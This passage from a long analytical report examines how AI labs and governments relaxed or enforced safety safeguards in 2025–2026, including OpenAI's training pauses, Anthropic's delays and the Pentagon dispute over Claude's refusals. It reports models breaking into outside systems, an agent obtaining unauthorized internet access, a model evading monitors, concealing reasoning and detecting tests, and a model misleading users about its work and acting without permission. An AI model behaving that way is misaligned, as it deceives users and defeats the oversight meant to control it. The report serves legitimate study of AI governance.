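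xAI, Musk's AI company, had a numerical rule, so its case is easier to check. Under the framework it published in August 2025, it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a bigger danger with models that act on computers, as coding models do. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit.

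### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's most serious allegation concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI may also have broken California's SB 53, which has required large developers to follow their own frameworks since January 2026.

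OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards are needed only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

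Critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and thezvi reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

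OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently on the two questions. It was unsure whether the model had reached the cyber threshold, so it assumed the model had. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on indirect tests and assumed the model fell short. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have had to add the safeguards before release.

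The timing also looks bad, because OpenAI published its reading of the rule together with the model that the rule might have held back. SB 53 lets a company revise its framework, so OpenAI could have clarified the wording first, as the Midas Project argued it should have. On the other hand, OpenAI disclosed the issue in its system card, so critics could make their case from published documents. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

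Five months later, some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face might have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI's policy called for pausing their development.

### Staff who spoke out

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very powerful AI under human control. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products." OpenAI then moved the team's members to other parts of the company. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported, again from unnamed sources, that the company never delivered the share of computing power it had promised for such work. That October OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, and Campbell, who worked on that team, left.

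A reorganization can be harmless, since safety researchers may have more influence inside a product team than in a separate one. Campbell complained that she saw no opening at OpenAI for the work she had been doing.

In June 2024 a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees published the "right to warn" open letter. One current and one former employee of Google DeepMind also signed. The letter called on AI companies to stop using agreements that bar staff from criticizing them, and to set up an anonymous process for raising safety concerns. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. The letter did not list particular checks that companies had skipped, so it is mainly evidence that staff felt unable to speak about risks.

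Two resignations in autumn 2026 drew more attention. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Coxon and other former insiders testified before the New York City Council in October. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the council how big the risk was.

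David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than most because the person in charge of those reports should know how safety tests affected decisions. But it is hard to check, and it does not identify a safeguard that somebody bypassed.

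The companies defended themselves to British MPs in October. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that OpenAI pointed to a model whose release it had scrapped over safety concerns, and that Anthropic called its safety processes "rigorous."

In November 2026 Axios reported, after talking to more than two dozen people, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. This is the broadest recent account of opinion inside the two labs, but it mostly concerns what staff expect their executives to do, and Axios talked to few people compared with the thousands the companies employ.

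### Biases in the testimony

People who resign in protest are not typical employees. Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%, and some of the others who spoke out in 2024 had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks very seriously. Someone with those beliefs will consider a schedule reckless when a colleague finds it only tight. But people who resign in protest also tend to work on safety teams, where they are more likely than other staff to know that somebody shortened a test.

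Financial incentives, however, discourage staff from criticizing their company. OpenAI's standard exit papers once barred departing staff from criticizing it, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth. Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, said he signed only to keep his shares and that the agreement was secret (Fortune reproduced his post). Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. The company dropped the clause. Even without it, staff who own shares lose money if a scandal hurts the company. Todor Markov, a former employee who backed a court filing in Musk's case, told Fortune (2025) that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose if Musk won.

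Court testimony is better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because witnesses speak under oath and the other side can question them, but it has its own slant. Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how they used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. Under cross-examination, Campbell gave the "speculative opinion" that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own xAI. Dates can also be unreliable. Piedmont Exedra, reporting on her testimony, put the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024, but the Washington Post had reported in July that its members were already working elsewhere.

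Several news stories may also rely on the same few people. The Post and the Financial Times both used unnamed sources, so readers can't tell how independent the two accounts are.

Few people see the record of a decision, even inside a lab. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed," and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised and whether it had kept those promises. An employee in that position could miss a real bypass or mistake a legitimate change for one. Company denials can't replace the record either, as Microsoft's denial about India shows.

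Researchers could reduce these biases by asking a random sample of staff the same question, for example whether they had seen anyone shorten, postpone or skip a required safety check in the past year. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society to take a survey for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, and 51 replied. Nearly all agreed that labs should assess risks before deploying a model. But the questions were about what labs should do, so the answers don't show how often labs fail to do it.

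### Which routes recur

The cases fall unevenly across the five routes around a safeguard:

| Route | Cases | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging that the rule does not apply | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1, Deep Think, Grok Code Fast 1, GPT-5.3-Codex | Companies' own published rules, scores and explanations, except for GPT-4 Turbo |
| Applying it late or in part | GPT-4 in India, GPT-4o, the shorter tests of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card, computing power for Superalignment | Mostly staff and former staff |
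| Removing those who would object | Possibly the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams | Public reorganizations, with disputed motives |
| Using an exception or waiver | None | – |
| Rewriting the rule | None, though OpenAI's clarification for GPT-5.3-Codex comes close | – |

The India test fits the second route imperfectly, because Microsoft simply went ahead and the review came later.

No lab in these cases publicly invoked a competitor clause. Invoking one requires a lab to admit that it is lowering its safeguards, an admission it can avoid by calling a model experimental or not a frontier model. Outsiders caught most of the disputed judgments because the company had published both a rule and enough information about the model to check it against that rule. Where a lab publishes neither, similar judgments would go unnoticed.

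In most of these cases, the people involved also seem to have expected the model to be safe. Campbell saw little danger in the India test, and OpenAI's staff thought GPT-4o would pass. xAI is the clearest exception, since its model had already failed the company's own test. The other cases are evidence of how labs treat checks they expect to pass. A lab that expects to fail a check faces a harder choice, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence of how labs act in that situation.

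## When labs stopped to meet their own standards

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model it wanted to release was too dangerous to develop under its existing safeguards, and it slowed down. Over the next two months it twice halted parts of its training and cancelled a release. Anthropic also held models back that year. These cases count against the view that labs always get around a safeguard once it becomes burdensome. Their weight as evidence depends on what the companies gave up and who decided they could resume.

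### OpenAI in July and August

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

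On August 7, the finding that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down. The company paused Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and voluntarily told the White House it planned to delay the release, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported.

OpenAI decided in its own favor when it was unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy in February, but against itself when it was unsure about Astra in August. By September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. A high danger rating also advertises a model's abilities, so the admission may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Still, it bound the company to safeguards that it could have avoided with a more convenient reading of the tests.

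The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after the first finding. The delayed run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not by itself postpone this release. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave businesses access first so they could fix vulnerabilities, and that it described Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models.

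### What changed before Astra's release

OpenAI made some of the changes to its own research systems. Before the breach, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. Afterwards it monitored all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it monitored every use of the model with tools. It also isolated risky workloads, encrypted saved copies of the model, and began to require an alignment test before staff could use such a model internally.

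OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. In a test based on the July incident, Sol tried to get into off-limits systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Attempts to get forbidden hacking help from Astra still succeeded about one time in twelve, which is why OpenAI put other filters around it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than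 Sol. But the company still released a model that weakens monitoring, one of the main safeguards it had paused to strengthen in August.

OpenAI judged that it had met the standard, writing that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" under its framework. According to Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested. The outside testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

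An inconclusive result is weaker evidence than a finding of danger, and OpenAI had its own tests to rely on. But OpenAI had tightened its controls in August because it was unsure whether Astra was dangerous, and in September it released the model even though the testers were unsure whether it was safe. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a fuller account of the limits of its alignment evidence to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), including a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The correction is to OpenAI's credit, although it came too late for anyone who had relied on the original card.

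### The September halts

On September 20, an AI agent in a training run got internet access that OpenAI's controls should have prevented. An automatic shutdown failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If this was a highest-priority alert, the response took five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had set in August. The delay seems to have happened without anyone choosing to bypass the safeguard.

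OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and tightened its network restrictions. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it did so because the repairs were finished and it had found no easy way for an agent to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

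Outsiders could check part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a pilot review earlier in the year by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards. The two organizations said in October that they had not verified the fixes, so the public had only the company's word for them.

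That month, OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes continued a task without asking the user first, even using outside services when that could be risky. OpenAI said the cancellation had nothing to do with the training halt.

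This is the clearest known case of a lab holding back a model because it failed the lab's own standard. xAI, by contrast, released Grok Code Fast 1 after deciding that its limit did not apply to coding models. OpenAI could have made a similar argument, since its objection concerned a trade-off between caution and persistence, not a numerical limit.

Circumstances made the decision easier, though. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, so the pretraining was probably not wasted. It also had another model to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released the same week and pitched as close to Astra's quality at a much lower price, according to thezvi's *AI #188*.

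### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI's most specific figure is its estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used for the inference it monitors (running models, as opposed to adjusting their weights). A lab that spent half its computing power on monitored inference would therefore need about 10% more in total. The figure varies a lot between workloads and leaves out engineers' time. OpenAI now also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, and says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost."

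Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the lower estimate is four times the maximum fine under California's SB 53. A lab that expects to pay for its own accidents therefore has a stronger financial reason to prevent them than the fine gives it.

The delays probably cost more than the computing power, but OpenAI gave no figure for them when it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research." Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, by wrongly flagging it. A customer whose long task stops halfway may try a rival's model.

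These overheads alone do not show how strongly competition pushes a lab to drop the safeguards. In the formal models, that pressure depends on how much a safeguard lowers the lab's chance of winning. A 20% overhead might barely change that chance if the lab has computing power to spare, but might lower it a great deal if chips are the lab's main constraint.

### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic's first major restriction of the year was on Claude Mythos Preview, which had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, according to thezvi's *AI #163*. In April, Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to cybersecurity companies through Project Glasswing so that they could fix important software first. The company released a safer version in June, and one of its product managers told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative"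 with it.

No published rule seems to have required Anthropic to hold back Mythos. The company had dropped its pause commitment in February, and none of the four capability thresholds in its policy is mainly about cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a very skeptical blog post, quotes this as an example of real restraint that got much less attention than Anthropic's later, shorter delay.

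In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that a public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as a year earlier.

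Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on October 26, disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in pretraining its next model. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) presented the delay as one of several voluntary steps. Anthropic would start pretraining in January instead of November, or later if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes how Anthropic is using the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The fixes are evidence of effort, but an outsider cannot infer from them how many serious weaknesses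 remain.

Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards for more capable systems, and it limited internal use of one model while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. The limit on internal use is unusual because release rules don't cover that stage. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, to give staff time to examine the model. Amodei wants Congress to require every lab to wait longer than that.

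The 14-day wait does not apply to safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The wait probably also slows the company by much less than 14 days per model. Researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime, so Anthropic loses only the new model's advantage over the previous one for two weeks.

### What six weeks buys

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modeled the effect of the training delay. Its median estimate was that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or one day for every two to three weeks of delay.

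The estimate is a forecast, and others could model the delay differently, but a large gap between the two numbers makes sense. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, so the model it starts training in January will use better methods than it would have in November. Rivals also keep working. Even if the delay had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, a company moving at twice its old pace would be back on its old trend six weeks after restarting.

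The delay could still be worthwhile. Its stated purpose is to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work by hundreds of people might achieve that without delaying anything dangerous. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took this view of OpenAI's August pause. She argued that pacing does not mean a fixed delay, and that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. He expected market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside the company to determine how long such efforts last.

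Amodei defends Anthropic's steps mainly by their effect on other companies. He describes a "Race to the Top," in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and rivals then copy those practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely.

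thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would recognize that point and then actually stop. The Tech Trenches post makes a simpler objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. Its author does believe that the company moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. But products "shipped on schedule," in effect, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The author concedes that an index change was also forcing funds to buy the stock that day. Whatever caused the rise, investors did not treat six weeks as a serious loss.

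### What rivals released in the same weeks

OpenAI paused training on September 20, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon around the time OpenAI resumed training. In November, while Anthropic's pretraining was on hold, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (thezvi, *AI #196*). By the time Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, it had released four Gemini 4 models in quick succession, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, during its own delay.

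No rival visibly slowed down in response to a pause. That fits Karnofsky's prediction that competitors would treat one lab's caution as an opportunity, but not Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that they would ease off. But releases are a poor test of either claim. The models released in November mostly resulted from decisions companies had made months earlier, and the public learned of Anthropic's delay only from a prospectus in late October. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model also concerns a lab that can convincingly commit to caution, and neither company that paused made a commitment outsiders could verify.

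One less demanding measure did spread. In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI, and that he, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's wider proposal to slow down. thezvi praises the commitment but says neither company has fully kept it, because both have intellectual property to protect. So the race to the top may work for practices that do not make a company fall behind its competitors.

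### What the pauses have in common

| Held back | Length | Trigger | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos | February to June | Skill at finding software flaws | Use by selected security organizations |
| Some reinforcement learning at OpenAI | Two weeks | Hugging Face breach | Other research and product work |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The breach and Astra's possible Critical capability | Smaller runs and preparations to release Astra |
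| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days | An agent's unauthorized internet access | Work with less capable models |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Misleading and unauthorized behavior in tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Stricter internal standard | Smaller-scale research and product releases |

Most of the pauses followed an incident that outsiders could see or a dangerous ability that the company had measured. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's training delay is the exception, although it came after a summer of incidents that included Anthropic's disclosure on July 30 that its models had hacked three organizations. The pattern may partly reflect which pauses become public, because a lab that has just admitted to a breach has more reason to announce a pause than one that quietly delays a run.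 Without the stock offering, Anthropic's delay might have stayed private for longer.

Incidents also change a lab's incentives. In the worked game, a lab keeps its safeguard when it expects to bear enough of the losses from an accident. After July, OpenAI faced an expensive investigation, hostile lawmakers and the possible loss of more safety staff. Stopping for two weeks could have been profitable as well as responsible. The pauses therefore show that labs don't always bypass safeguards under pressure, but they are consistent with labs responding to incentives.

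The pauses that have ended lasted weeks, except for Anthropic's restriction on Mythos, which lasted about four months. By its own account, Anthropic was several months ahead at the time. That fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a bigger lead allows more caution. None of these cases shows a lab waiting while a rival overtook it.

Finally, each company set its own standard, tested itself against it and decided when it had done enough. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators had access only because the companies allowed it. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from METR's report on Anthropic's pace, saying the evidence could help competitors move faster. That may be true, but without the evidence readers can't check METR's conclusion.

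If Anthropic extends its delay in January while OpenAI and Google are releasing better models, that will be stronger evidence of restraint than any pause so far, because the company will be giving up its competitive position, not just part of a lead.

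## How governments have relaxed and imposed safeguards

Governments can relax their own safeguards, as labs do, and can also press labs to relax theirs. The clearest official explanation of why a government might do so is a January 9, 2026 memo on AI strategy from Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, to senior Pentagon leaders.

### The Pentagon's strategy memo

In his 2026 strategy for the Department of War (the administration's name for the defense department), Hegseth treats military AI as a race and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment means how reliably an AI does what its developers and users intend. He ordered officials to get the newest commercial models to the military within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

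He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements," meaning those that Congress has not written into law. His list of "blockers" includes testing, certification and authorizations to operate. An authorization to operate is an official's formal decision that a system's security risks are acceptable, and a system normally needs one to run on a military network. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that when Hegseth presented the strategy at SpaceX's headquarters, he described a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can also take obstacles to his deputy.

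The board's waiver power is broad because the department wrote many of its testing rules itself. No statute requires it to keep even its directive on autonomous weapons. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may never learn how often it waives tests. The unclassified text also requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, but no comparable reports on failures. An official who skips a test will immediately look better in those reports, while any harm may appear much later or in another unit.

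The department's argument has some force. Models improve every few months, so a certification process that takes a year can deliver a system that is already out of date. If an opponent has better tools in a war, the delay could lead to deaths. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate among Harvard students in which one team argued that the greatest danger was falling behind technologically, and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. The other team replied that speed does not produce security by itself, and that AI's abilities could outgrow the institutions meant to govern them.

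Hegseth ranked the two risks for the whole department without estimating either, which weakens his argument. Moving fast is probably right for software that drafts reports, where mistakes are easy to fix, but much harder to defend for software that helps choose targets, because an unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who use it.

The memo concerns how the military adopts AI more than how labs do research, so it is only indirect evidence about safeguards inside labs. But it affects the labs as suppliers. The 30-day target favors companies that hand over new models quickly. Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, which would remove the limits that labs place on military customers, such as those Anthropic had in its terms.

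### Anthropic's refusal

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists as undisputed that these limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the department used the model nor stop it.

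In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. This second threat implied that the military needed a company that the first treated as a danger to it.

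Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of Americans.

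In the worked game with two labs, both labs keep a safeguard if the penalty for skipping it is large enough. Here the government instead penalized Anthropic for keeping one. Another lab was ready to supply the same service, so the government lost less by punishing Anthropic than it would have if all the labs had refused.

Anthropic survived the penalty easily. It warned the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But within days its app reached the top of Apple's download chart, and by September its reported valuation exceeded $900 billion. A smaller lab that depended on government contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

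### What the courts and the June memo settled

Hegseth had made the designations under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the first designation unlawful. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that, one day after the formal designation, an under secretary had emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. She concluded that the government had illegally retaliated against a critic, although the department was free to choose another supplier.

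On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute about an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Commanders have good reason to worry about a tool that might refuse an order during a battle.

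The second statute covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulation, even when done with good intentions. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now label any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes.

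That reasoning could affect safeguards unrelated to the battlefield. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse to help make biological and chemical weapons. The judges did not object to this, but their definition of manipulation does not clearly exclude it. A lab that wants Pentagon contracts therefore has a new reason to train its models to refuse fewer requests.

The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.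 The ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

Neither court decided who should set the limits on military AI. Trump had answered part of that question on June 5 in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, assess it in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. They explain that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, and that no company may disable or materially change a system in use without the government's approval. The memorandum also prohibits unlawful domestic surveillance and gives the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons.

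Anthropic's two limits thus became matters for the government to decide. But Vinh Nguyen points out that the memorandum doesn't specify whether the lab, the executive, the courts or Congress determines what is lawful. If the executive decides, a ban on unlawful surveillance prohibits only what the executive's own lawyers consider unlawful.

NSPM-11 also requires testing before deployment and monitoring afterward, even though Hegseth has described testing as a blocker. Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change from the Biden-era memorandum it replaced, and his main doubt is whether this White House will carry out the new one.

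### Repeals and postponements

The repeal of Executive Order 14110 is the best example of a government dropping a safeguard on AI development itself, whereas the military dispute concerned how a customer used finished models. President Biden signed the order in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

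Trump had promised the repeal during his campaign, so it was not a response to any particular model or finding. In a later order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he takes credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers and researchers. That is a reason for the repeal, but he published no estimate of the added risk. The practical loss is hard to judge because the Commerce Department proposed a regular reporting system in 2024 but never finished it. After the repeal, labs could still test their models but no longer had to show the government the results.

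The EU has postponed the part of its AI Act that was due to impose requirements in August 2026 on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. It also presented the change as part of a campaign to simplify digital rules and help European companies compete.

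The first reason is a good one, because a company can't reliably meet a standard that doesn't exist yet, but it also suits companies that wanted less regulation anyway. The delay came shortly before the rules were due to take effect, which looks bad, but it had more independent approval than the American repeal because the EU had to amend a law in public. It also left in place the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Those duties matter more to frontier labs than the delayed rules do, so the postponement is weak evidence that Europe has relaxed its safeguards on AI research.

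Other governments were moving in a similar direction. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) lists the EU's withdrawal of a proposed law on liability for AI, repeated delays to British AI legislation, and a US proposal to ban most state AI laws without replacing them. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. These examples are better evidence of a change in governments' attitudes than of bypassed safeguards, because a new name doesn't necessarily weaken an institute's tests and most of the other examples involve rules that governments never adopted.

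### New controls in June 2026

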